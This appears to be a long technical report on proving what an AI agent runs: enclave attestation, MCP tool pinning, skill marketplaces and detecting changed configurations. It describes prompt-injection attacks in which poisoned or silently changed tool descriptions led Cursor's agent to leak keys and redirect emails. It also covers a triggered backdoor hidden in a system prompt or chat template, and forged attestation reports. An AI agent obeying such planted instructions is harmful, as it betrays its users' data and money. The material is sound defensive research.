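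Renewal is harder to demonstrate in software. Siddique acknowledges that a program can mark itself as "expired" while a copy of the key remains in memory.

### Apple's public list of approved software

A measurement is useful only if the person checking it knows which software it stands for. Few iPhone owners could build a server image and compute its hash. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduces a service where the phone checks the measurement for its owner when an AI request needs a larger model than the phone can run.

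Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production version. Phones send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software, and Apple records the releases in a log that it can add to but not alter. If the chips and phones work as described, Apple can't route one person's requests to a special version without listing that version where security researchers could find it.

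Users still have to trust Apple a great deal, since it designs the server chips, writes the server software and makes the phones that check both. Apple has commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that provisions these servers. This helps with the part of the process users can't observe, but auditors examine procedures over a set period and can't vouch for every chip.

The number of companies involved has also grown. *苹果确认采用英伟达GPU 顶级云端AI部署在谷歌云* (Sina, 2026) reported in June that Apple was extending the service to NVIDIA graphics processors in Google's cloud. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reported that the new Siri runs on NVIDIA chips and a custom version of Google's Gemini model. Users whose requests are processed there also depend on NVIDIA's hardware and Google's data centres.

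Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish the software of a comparable service for businesses. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere wants to let independent auditors confirm that the software doesn't log, export or leak data. Until then, customers can learn that the servers run the version Cohere specified, but they have to trust Cohere about what that version does.

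### Proving that a safety filter ran

Fennel might not want to show the payment company its whole system prompt. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this situation. It proves only that an agent's answer went through a particular guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs and outputs.

The guardrail is open source and runs inside a wrapper program in an Amazon enclave. Amazon's system measures the wrapper at launch, but the developer's private agent loads afterwards and is not measured. For each answer, the enclave produces a signed report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. A user can compute both values and compare them with the report.

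The researchers edited the guardrail's code ten times, and altered the report and the answer a hundred times each. The checks detected every change. Running in the enclave made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and producing each report took about a tenth of a second. Because the enclave needs a lot of memory, the rented machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $138 a month instead of $7, which Fennel could easily afford.

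However, much of the important computation happened elsewhere. The agent used GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's servers, and the wrapper also reached the content filter, a language model, over the internet. The attestation proved that the wrapper sent its requests to certain addresses, but anyone relying on it had to trust the companies at those addresses to answer with the intended models.

The filter also caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the tests. A dishonest developer can study the open-source guardrail and look for ways around it, so the researchers insist that nobody should advertise their proof as a proof of safety. For Fennel, a $50 limit enforced by the refund software would be a better safeguard because ordinary code can apply it without errors of judgement.

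### Checks that run inside the same process

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) checks the parts that Proof-of-Guardrail leaves out. It compares an agent's model, tool and system prompt with approved versions before the model handles a request. Nguyen and Husain tested it on simulated organisations whose agents send each other requests.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks stopped without the check | Attacks stopped with the check |
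|---|---|---|
| The model | 0% | 100% |
| A tool | 81% | 100% |
| The system prompt | 27% | 100% |

In the first row, the substitute model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, performed its task, so nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap. When attackers changed a tool or a prompt instead, the models sometimes refused the resulting harmful request on their own.

The perfect scores in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem, because the attacker had changed one of the values that the check compared. In the simulation, the check ran once per request in the same process as the agent and produced no signed report. An intruder who controlled that process could edit the comparison along with the prompt. The tool check compared the names of the code module and function, so it would apparently miss an edit inside the function that left both names unchanged.

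The researchers have also released a package that organisations can install. The calling agent's host sends a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiving organisation compares it with the approved record. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host could send a false report, which is the problem Fennel's payment company started with. The package would still reveal honest mistakes, such as an outdated prompt on a well-run server. The published results come from the simulation, not the package.

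| System | What produces the measurement | What it covers | Whom the person checking has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Custody Manifest | The server's processor and, if required, its graphics processor | The serving software | The chip makers, the two signers and the broker |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple's servers | The published software image | Apple and, for some requests, NVIDIA and Google |
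| Proof-of-Guardrail | Amazon's enclave system | The wrapper and guardrail code | Amazon and the companies that run the models |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure, simulation | The process that runs the agent | Model, tool and system prompt | Whoever controls that process |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure, package | The calling agent's host | Model, tools and system prompt | Whoever controls that host |

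The systems that provide hardware evidence measure programs, while the one that directly measures the model, tools and prompt provides no hardware evidence. Fennel would need to combine the two approaches by putting the code that checks the prompt inside a measured image.

### Approved software that is unsafe

Attestation has the same limit as a signature, since software can match its approved measurement and still be harmful. Siddique gives the example of a serving program with a function for exporting the weights. If the builder approved that program, a server running it gets the key and can export the weights.

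A software flaw can also make the measurement misleading. If Fennel's wrapper let the agent run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, the agent could switch off the guardrail after launch, and the report would still contain the approved measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting anything loaded after launch to text that the enclave can't execute. This would work for Fennel's system prompt and help pages, but an agent that writes and runs code would need a separate enclave or some other barrier.

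### Components left out of the measurement

Fennel's adapter, tool definitions and memory notes load after launch. If the measured script doesn't check them, the payment company could receive a report that shows no problems even though the agent has a $500 refund limit.

Attestation reports can generally include some data that the measured program chooses. Jin and colleagues put the hash of the question and answer there. Fennel's harness could put in a hash of the resolved configuration, including the exact prompt and tool list. The payment company would trust that hash because it has checked the measurement of the code that produced it. The *Agent Manifest SDK*, an early software package from agentrust-io, which also hosts the Weight Custody Manifest, aims to tie ten parts of an agent to its deployment in a single record.

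Memory notes fit this scheme badly. Google announced in *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, September 2026) that its counterpart to Apple's service would keep a persistent memory for users across their devices. An enclave can keep such notes private and intact, and a report could include their hash, but as with Fennel's signed manifest, nobody has an approved hash to compare it with.

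Abdollahi and colleagues designed a system for suppliers who don't want to reveal their parts to each other. It puts the model, the agent's code and each connected application in a separate enclave. Each supplier checks its own enclave's report before sending in the weights or the prompt. The design added less than 5.15% to the running time in a test on a prototype board. They used a prototype because nobody yet sold processors with the Arm enclave technology that the design requires.

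### Attacks on the enclaves themselves

Everything so far assumes that the processor's signing key stays secret and that its measurements are accurate. Since 2025, several teams have shown that an attacker with physical access to a server can break this assumption cheaply.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes WireTap, an attack disclosed in September 2025 on an older Intel enclave technology. The researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment. They used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network and received the network's secret.

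The *TEE.fail* attack followed a month later and affected newer Intel and AMD servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted signing keys from Intel machines whose status was fully trusted and up to date. They then ran AI workloads without any protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation, partly because they could present another computer's GPU attestation report as their own. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker with $159 of parts could make their own virtual machine on an Intel server report the measurement of a legitimate one.

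Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of these technologies' protections. Intel has also indicated that it can't fix the encryption in existing chips with an update, according to Chuang and colleagues.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) instead proposes proving who manages the machine. The owner of a guarded data centre signs a certificate for each processor's unique number. The payment company compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence, which takes about 5 milliseconds. An attacker couldn't pass this check with a key stolen from a processor outside the data centre, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that processor's number. Intel and AMD have their own mechanisms for this, but each works only with its maker's chips.

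This is a sensible defence, but it requires some of the trust in the cloud provider that enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary. It also depends on where the server is. The payment company has good reason to believe the report if Fennel rents a server in a large provider's data centre, because Fennel's staff can't touch the hardware. It has less reason to believe it if the server is in Fennel's office, where Fennel has physical access to the machine whose configuration it is trying to prove.

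The Weight Custody Manifest is meant for that harder situation. Siddique told Pogorelec that it "protects the model from the customer", and the customer may own the building. Pogorelec points out that the broker can't tell a genuine processor's signature from one made with a stolen key, and that OPAQUE refers readers to research on physical attacks without claiming to have solved the problem.

Guarding the building doesn't stop a malicious provider whose attack needs only software. *Mior* (2026) demonstrates such an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets the host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes a second attack, Skyfall, that exposes data in the same kind of virtual machine.

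For Fennel's payment company, attestation is still much better than an unsigned message from the server. It rules out careless mistakes and ordinary intruders, who would have to break the processor's protection as well as edit a file. But if a cloud provider or server owner is determined to cheat, the evidence is considerably weaker than vendors' descriptions of their enclaves imply.

### Changes after the check

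A launch measurement describes the software as it was at start-up. If the payment company asks for a new report every hour, the processor signs the company's new random number each time, but the measurement in the report doesn't change. Renewal under the Weight Custody Manifest would therefore detect a withdrawn approval or a revoked certificate, but might miss an edit made in memory ten minutes earlier. In one of the DDRop demonstrations, the host read a running virtual machine's protected memory while the machine's attestation status stayed the same.

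Weights are exposed to this problem because they may sit in a graphics processor's memory for weeks. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack that altered data in the memory of NVIDIA workstation cards despite their error correction. On one card, it led to full control of the host computer. The attack shows that a hash computed at start-up can't guarantee what is in a card's memory later, although it doesn't show that the same method works on data-centre chips in confidential mode.

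Fennel's measured script could hash the weights again each night and put the result in the next report. It would have to read them from the graphics processor, because hashing the file on disk wouldn't check the copy in use. The weights would also have to be in the same form as when Fennel first hashed them, since serving software may rearrange or convert them when it loads them. A nightly restart from the measured image is simpler and removes most changes made in memory, though an attacker could repeat them the next day.

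*WarpGuard* (2026) works towards attesting the path a program takes while it runs on both kinds of processor. This evidence could reveal that someone had diverted the serving program after launch. An altered weight is harder to detect, because the program can follow exactly the same path with different numbers.

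## Controlling which tools an agent loads

A measured start-up script can compare Fennel's tool definitions with the approved copy, but the agent keeps fetching definitions after start-up. The definitions come from a server that may belong to another company and can send different ones an hour later. Tool descriptions influence which tools the model calls, as in the experiment with two identical tools, and one tool's description can change how the agent uses another.

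Suppose the payment company takes over the tool server for `issue_refund`. Fennel's engineers wrote the original tool, so they could read its code and knew when it changed. After the takeover, they can see only what the server sends them.

### How an agent gets its tool list

Agents commonly connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a new version on 28 July 2026, it counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of that version's specification, describes an exchange that would go like this for Fennel:

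1. The harness sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server replies with each tool's name, description and input schema, which is a formal list of the parameters the tool accepts. The reply also gives a time for which the harness may keep the list, five minutes in the specification's example.
3. The harness puts the definitions into the model's input. When the model picks a tool, the harness sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the chosen values.
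4. If the list changes, the server sends a short notice to any harness that has subscribed to such notices.
5. The harness requests the list again.

The notice doesn't describe the change. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a server may send the notice only to a harness that has asked for it, and even then the specification only recommends sending it. A dishonest server can leave it out, and Fennel's harness will still receive the new definitions the next time it requests the list.

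According to its changelog, the Model Context Protocol (2026) no longer allows a server's tool list to vary between connections. The list may still depend on the login sent with the request, so an auditor who uses a different login might not see the tools available to Fennel's agent.

The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It has no rule about asking that person again when a tool's definition changes, so each harness's programmers have to decide whether to ask.

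### Approval that stays with a name

An agent that loads a malicious tool can leak private data. In an experiment that the security company Invariant Labs reported in its *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), a tool for adding two numbers had hidden instructions in its description. The programming agent in Cursor, a code editor, followed them and sent the tool the user's settings file and a private login key. Cursor asked for approval first, but didn't show all the data that the agent was about to send.

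In a second experiment, the description of the adding tool contained instructions about a trusted email tool from another server. Cursor's agent then sent every email to the researchers' address, even when the user named a different recipient. The agent did not have to call the malicious tool, because the tool's description was already in the model's input.

Invariant Labs warned that a server could add such instructions after the user had approved its tools, an attack that security researchers call a rug pull. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts a demonstration from the same month. A server offered a harmless "random fact of the day" tool, then changed the tool's description. The new description led the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to a stranger through the WhatsApp tool the user already trusted.

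No single update could fix this, because many products handled tool descriptions the same way. Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full descriptions, pinning them by hash and limiting what could pass between servers. It also released a scanner to detect poisoned and changed descriptions (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reports that the scanner hashed only the description, so it missed changes to a tool's parameters, and that later versions dropped the check.

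Cursor fixed a related flaw in how it approved tool servers. A project's settings file can contain the command that starts a tool server, and Cursor asked the user to approve each server once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu found in *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) that Cursor tied this approval to the server's name and did not check the command again. Anyone who could edit a shared project could therefore replace an approved, harmless command with a malicious one, which then ran each time a colleague opened the project. The flaw has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10 (The Hacker News, *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability*, 2025).

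The researchers reported it on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Any edit to the command, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt.

That fix covers the command that starts a server, but not necessarily the definitions the server sends once it is running. In September 2026, Ameur and colleagues examined this in eight products, testing four, reading the source code of a fifth and relying on documentation for the other three. In the tests, a server changed a file-reading tool partway through a session. The new version kept the same name and description but lacked an earlier restriction and had a parameter for an outside web address.

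None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined asked the user to approve the expanded tool. One of them, a software kit from Vercel, could flag the change if a developer had turned on that option. Cursor was one of two products whose behaviour couldn't be determined, because its documentation doesn't cover such changes.

### What public registries contain

Operators often find tool servers through the public MCP registry. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed something without changing any identifier. That figure includes servers with only minor changes, such as a reworded description. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither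 the registry nor an agent that uses the server can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so Fennel couldn't use it to find out when `issue_refund` had changed. Among servers that changed, the median time from first publication to first change was less than a day.

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers and found no poisoned tool descriptions. The scanner looked for known patterns and would miss disguised instructions, but the result suggests crude attacks like those in Invariant Labs' experiments are rare in this registry. Servers open to the network without proper access controls were far more common, at an estimated 6.8% after correcting for false alarms.

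### Malicious and careless skills

Many agents also load skills, which are folders of instructions for a particular task, often with scripts. An agent can write its own skills, and people also download them from public marketplaces.

Estimates of how many agent skills are malicious vary widely. *SkillGate* (2026) reports that a campaign called ClawHavoc placed 1,184 malicious packages on the ClawHub marketplace in February 2026, about 20% of its listings. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues that collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious from their behaviour. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and found 82 (0.06%) that hid a harmful function behind a useful one.

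The February figure comes from one large attack on the marketplace when it was still small. By March, ClawHub had 48,682 skills, so the same packages would have made up about 2.4% of it even if nobody had removed any. The later percentages are probably too low, because they leave out whatever the detectors missed, and the 0.06% also leaves out malicious skills that didn't hide their purpose.

Counts of skills can also overstate the number of attackers. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) sampled 6,309 listings by popularity from two marketplaces and scanned them between 28 July and 25 August 2026. Publishers in one marketplace had an average of 4.1 listings each. *MalSkillBench* (2026) concludes that its 703 malicious skills from ClawHub come mostly from a few large campaigns. Of those skills, 86.3% first asked the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite, so forbidding the agent to install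 software would have stopped many of them.

Authors also publish dangerous skills by accident. For *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues screened all 48,682 ClawHub skills automatically and reviewed 3,428 flagged cases by hand. They confirmed 315 skills in which text the agent supplied could run as a command on the user's machine.

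The researchers then gave a live agent 200 flagged skills, along with outside content containing hidden instructions. The agent ran the planted command in 48.5% of cases, but the command ran through a flaw in the skill in only 5%. In almost all the other cases where it ran, the agent's own command line ran it before the skill had started. An operator who carefully vets every skill but lets the agent build commands from untrusted text would therefore still be exposed to most of these attacks.

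### The refund tool gains a parameter

Suppose the payment company adds an optional parameter, `pay_to`, to `issue_refund`, so shops can send a refund to a different card. Fennel's existing calls still work, and the $50 limit still applies. But a customer who has someone else's order number could now ask the agent to refund that order to the customer's own card.

Ameur and colleagues describe a real tool for running commands that gained a parameter for choosing which program interprets them. If an operator wrote rules about permitted commands for one interpreter, those rules might fail with another.

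The usual controls respond very differently to `pay_to`:

| Control | What happens when `pay_to` appears |
|---|---|
| Approval by tool name | The agent can use the parameter on its next call |
| Hash of the description only | The check passes if the description hasn't changed |
| Hash of the whole definition | The harness detects the change and asks Fennel to approve it |
| Signed definition | The signature is valid, because the payment company made the change |
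| Allowlist of tool names | The tool is still on the list |
| Approval of every refund | A colleague can notice the parameter if the prompt displays it |
| Fixed list of permitted parameters | The harness rejects any call that contains `pay_to` |

Hashing the tool's whole definition is the simplest control that detects the change. The harness can then keep showing the model the old definition and reject calls that don't fit it, so refunds continue while an engineer reads the new one. The engineer also needs to ask the payment company which card the server chooses when a call leaves out `pay_to`, because that may not be in the definition.

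Pinning adds approval requests. Ameur and colleagues estimated how many from 604 releases of 39 public tool servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. Requiring approval again after every change to an existing tool would have meant 2,004 approvals, 807 of them for changes to only a title or description. Their own rule, which requires approval only when the parameters might let the agent do something new, needed 645. A simpler rule, which requires approval only when old calls stop working, needed 617 but silently accepted 412 changes that widened what a tool would accept. The simpler rule would have accepted Fennel's `pay_to` change.

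Their rule suits someone who has dozens of tools and trusts the people writing the descriptions. But it doesn't cover descriptions, so it would have missed the WhatsApp attack. Fennel has only three tools and should hash everything.

Signed definitions help against an intruder who takes over the payment company's server but not its signing key. Ameur and colleagues describe a proposal, ETDI, that signs each version of a tool and requires new approval whenever the version changes. Fennel needs the new approval because a genuine supplier can sign a change that Fennel doesn't want. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes another design, which signs MCP tool lists, checks that they are recent and records them in a public log.

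Kraishan recommends that the MCP registry store every version of each tool definition, publish the differences between versions and treat a new host as a change that needs fresh consent. Until it does, Fennel can keep its own small registry of approved definitions in its code repository, where two people already have to approve a change.

### Allowlists, permissions and separate servers

An allowlist lets an administrator decide which tools the agent may use, whatever a server offers. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a closed list for each server, which the harness checks at every call. In its example, the list includes searching a mailbox but not deleting all the messages, so the harness rejects a delete request before it reaches the network. Such a list would stop the payment company's server from adding a `close_account` tool to Fennel's agent, but it would not detect a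 change to a tool already on the list.

Operators can also set permissions for each tool. Koch notes that GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, lets organisations allow a tool, forbid it or require a person's approval, and that the programming agent Cline has approval rules for individual tools. Fennel could let the agent use `look_up_order` freely and require approval for `issue_refund` above $50. The rule should cover the tool's parameters as well as its name. Otherwise, permission to call `issue_refund` would extend to anything the payment company adds to the tool. Fennel also shouldn't rely on a server's claim that a tool is read-only, because under the MCP specification, clients should not trust such labels unless they trust the server.

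Separating tool servers from each other is harder. Two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, so the specification recommends adding a server identifier to each tool's name. It warns against using a server's self-reported name as the identifier, because another server may have the same one. Identifiers keep calls from going to the wrong server, but they would not have prevented Invariant Labs' email attack, in which the model called the right tool with the wrong recipient.

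Running each server in its own isolated environment wouldn't have prevented that attack either, since the model still read both descriptions together. Fennel would have to split the agent into two instances. One could search the help pages through an outside server, and the other, which never sees that server's text, could issue refunds. The first would pass the second only an order number and an amount, and ordinary software would check both. This requires an extra model call and some engineering, which is probably worthwhile for a tool that moves money.

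### Changes behind an unchanged description

The payment company could also change what `issue_refund` does without changing its definition. For example, it could start deducting a fee from each refund, or a compromised server could send copies of order records elsewhere. The name, description and parameters would stay the same, so their hash would too. Ameur and colleagues tried such a change against every rule they compared, including full pinning, and it succeeded each time.

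*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways this can happen. A supplier can change the tool's code or move the server, and an attacker can compromise one of the software packages it uses. A server can also change in small steps, none of which looks suspicious alone.

Fennel's options depend on where the tool runs. Willison pointed out in April 2025 that MCP servers are usually programs that people install on their own computers. Fennel can pin such a program and all the packages it uses, and hash them in the manifest like any other software. In Kraishan's registry data, 73% of version records listed a package to install and 36% listed a remote address. Some listed both.

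Fennel can't hash the code that a remote server runs. It could ask the payment company for attestation evidence, just as the company asks Fennel for evidence about the agent. It could also send a test refund each night and check the amount that arrives, but a dishonest server might recognise the test. Limiting the damage is more dependable. Fennel can give the payment company only the data each refund needs and cap the daily total through its bank. It can also compare the amount each customer receives with the amount the agent requested.

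### How people answer approval prompts

Several of these controls end by asking a person to decide, and people decide badly when they are asked too often. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a deadline rather than trust.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of permission prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a sensible decision. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script but not what the script does. These numbers come from reported incidents, so they don't measure how often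 prompts work.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

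People who wrote standing rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%. That was 20 percentage points lower than for people who approved each action and 14.5 points lower than for the model. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the total time people spent wasn't reliably lower once it included writing the rules.

The participants mostly avoided deciding in advance, choosing "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes when the agent asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. They may be more careful with their own accounts, since the setting was artificial and nobody lost real money or data. Still, the group that approved each action separately let about 40% of unrequested actions through, even with only 18 prompts to answer.

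One possible improvement is to let an approval cover similar requests, so that people answer fewer prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) proposes ConLeash, a system that reuses an approval only while the agent uses the same tool within the same limits. The test of ConLeash had 16 participants, too few to show whether it prevents rare but serious mistakes.

Fennel can avoid some of this by sending each question to the person best able to answer it. A customer waiting for a refund can't judge whether `pay_to` is dangerous, and a support worker with a queue of complaints will probably approve it. An engineer should compare the old and new definitions side by side and decide once for all customers.

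Fennel should also group the questions by update. In the data from Ameur and colleagues, popular third-party servers accounted for 1,895 of the 2,004 approvals under full pinning, but those changes came in at most 228 updates. An engineer who reviewed each update as a whole would make one decision per update, and would be more likely to notice two changes that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

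## Detecting a changed configuration from its outputs

Fennel can't read the payment company's code, so it has to send a test refund and see what arrives. Customers and auditors are in the same position with Fennel's whole agent. They can't hash its files, so they would have to detect a change to the system prompt by asking the agent questions and reading its answers.

### Six kinds of change in DIB-Bench

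Su and colleagues built a benchmark, DIB-Bench, to measure how often such changes go unnoticed. They made six versions of a working agent, each with one component changed, and kept an unchanged version for comparison. Each version did 120 synthetic tasks, such as answering a question from a document, applying a policy, choosing a tool or refusing to reveal a secret. Running all seven versions three times with each of three pairs of models gave 7,560 scored examples.

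Fixed rules, a small open model (Qwen3-8B) and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano then marked the answers. The table gives the percentage that each accepted.

| What changed | Rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| The model | 95.2 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| The system prompt | 95.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| The tool definitions | 92.7 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| The retrieval documents or policy | 89.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
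| The recorded software versions | 97.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| The code that edits finished answers | 61.9 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| Average of the six changes | 88.6 | 89.3 | 94.1 |

To detect a change, an evaluator has to treat the changed and unchanged agents differently. The gap between the unchanged agent's acceptance rate and the changed agents' average was 9.0 percentage points for the rules, 10.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano. By that measure, Qwen3-8B did slightly better than the rules and GPT-5-nano did worse. Su and colleagues conclude that stronger evaluators miss more changes. The two models did accept more answers from the changed agents on average, but they also accepted more from the unchanged agent.

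The models were also marking quality, so a correct answer could score well even if it came from the wrong system. A second experiment is better evidence that such judges can't detect changes. The researchers asked GPT-5-nano directly to flag answers that seemed to come from a system that had departed from its declared policy. It flagged 54.0% of the unchanged agent's answers and 52.6% of those from the agent with the altered prompt, so its flags didn't help identify the altered agent.

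The rules detected changes well when a task happened to test the changed behaviour. On tasks about keeping secrets, they accepted none of the answers from the agent with altered editing code, but on some other tasks they accepted nearly all of its answers. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one was also fairly easy to detect, since a stricter set of rules accepted only 38.3% of the answers. In another pair, the substitute scored higher than the model it replaced, so a customer might have preferred it.

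Comparing manifests detected all six changes every time, which it was almost certain to do because each change altered a component that the manifest listed. As described earlier, it missed a change to the chat template, which the manifest didn't list, and flagged a harmless rewording. It also requires access to the agent's files, which a customer doesn't have.

The agents in these tests ran on models of at most 20 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were synthetic. The pattern was similar on two public benchmarks. On one set of maths problems, for example, the unchanged agent solved 27.7% and the changed ones solved 27.6%. A more realistic test used only 16 banking tasks, too few to support firm conclusions.

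### A change that waits for a trigger

Su and colleagues also added an instruction to the system prompt that applied only when a user's message contained a trigger token. On the ordinary tasks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this prompt made the same decision as the unchanged agent every time. On 58 separate tasks that contained the trigger, 81.0% of its answers were harmful.

The figure was 48.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 100% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper interprets this as harm increasing with capability, because a more capable model follows the hidden instruction more reliably. That's plausible, but three models from two families are weak evidence.

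When the researchers put the same logic in the chat template, which their manifest didn't list, the manifest check passed too. The 7-billion-parameter model then gave harmful answers to 86.2% of the triggered tasks.

### How many answers a test needs

The paper proves two results about how many answers a tester needs. Call the unchanged system A and the changed one B. For an input x, the total variation distance TV(A(x), B(x)) is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to the same set of answers. It is 0 if they respond in exactly the same way and 1 if they never give the same answer. The output shift ε is the average of this distance over the inputs that the tester draws from, a distribution D:

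ε = E[TV(A(x), B(x))], with x drawn at random from D

The first result limits every possible test. A test's advantage is how much more often it flags B than A. With N independent random samples:

advantage ≤ N × ε

The proof works because each extra sample adds at most ε to the total distance between the two sets of evidence. If ε is 0.001 and the tester collects 100 answers, that distance is at most 0.1, so a test that wrongly flags the unchanged system 5% of the time would flag the changed one at most 15% of the time. If ε is zero, the tester cannot tell the two systems apart with any number of samples.

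The second result gives a number that is always enough when ε is above zero. In that case, there is some set of question-and-answer pairs whose probability differs by ε between A and B. The tester counts how often such pairs turn up and checks whether the count is closer to what A or B would produce. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed frequency strays from the true one, keeps the chance of a wrong verdict to at most δ if:

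N ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ)

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 800 × 3.69, or about 2,950 answers.

The tester has to know which pairs to count, which generally requires knowing exactly how both systems behave. The formula can also greatly overestimate how many conversations the tester needs. If the $500 refund limit affects 1% of Fennel's conversations, the formula gives about 73,800. But 300 random conversations have a 95% chance of including an improper refund, and one such refund is enough to detect the change if the approved agent would never have paid it.

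An auditor who suspects this change could ask for a $200 refund. The theorem covers testers who draw their questions at random, so it doesn't limit an auditor who chooses them. Choosing well is hard when the change depends on a secret trigger. If one message in a million contains the trigger, a tester who sends random messages would need about a million on average to find it.

Su and colleagues' results don't show that ε is zero for their triggered prompt, although they treat it as zero. They compared decisions, and two answers can give the same decision in different words. Even identical answers can come from different probabilities. The hidden instruction was part of the model's input in every request, so it probably shifted those probabilities slightly. A perfect match on 120 tasks is also compatible with a difference on about 2.5% of all such tasks, and the match was as low as 96.6% across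 the three models.

The altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues tested fit the theorem better. They left the model's input unchanged until the trigger phrase appeared, so ε was zero for ordinary questions.

### Identifying the model by its answers

A model can sometimes be identified by its wording. Using 40 chosen questions, Su and colleagues identified which of three models was answering 76.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Two of the models gave identical answers to 37.5% of the questions, even though one had more than four times as many parameters as the other. The method targets only one of the six components they changed, so it would not identify a new system prompt or tool definition as the cause of a difference.

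Fingerprints have been most useful in the market for resold model access, where large deceptions seem to be common. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one service's version of one model) from three of the services, and 11 (45.83%) failed the fingerprint check.

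Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on medical exam questions when accessed through the three resellers, answering about 37% correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues caution that a low score shows that a reseller's service doesn't match the official one, but faulty software could be the cause. A fingerprint that matches another model is stronger evidence of substitution, though still not proof. The three services were chosen partly for their popularity, so the failure rate may not apply to the other 14.

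### Providers that substitute a cheaper model

A dishonest provider trying to avoid detection would choose a substitute that is harder to notice, such as a compressed copy of the advertised model, which is cheaper to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* by training classifiers to distinguish the original's text from the copy's. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, no better than chance, although earlier work had reached about 98% for models from different families.

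Standard benchmarks were poor at detecting a changed model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. Asking a model for its name was even less reliable, because the provider can put a false name in the system prompt.

A provider can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. Cai and colleagues tried this against a statistical test that compares two sets of answers. When only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider. The provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send those to the real model.

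Exact comparison with a trusted copy is not a reliable test, even though two copies should give the same answer at a temperature of zero. Across 100 questions, the researchers' own copies of two models never exactly reproduced the answers from commercial services. The researchers concluded that software tests can't reliably catch a determined cheat, and recommended hardware attestation instead.

### Tests that allow for numerical noise

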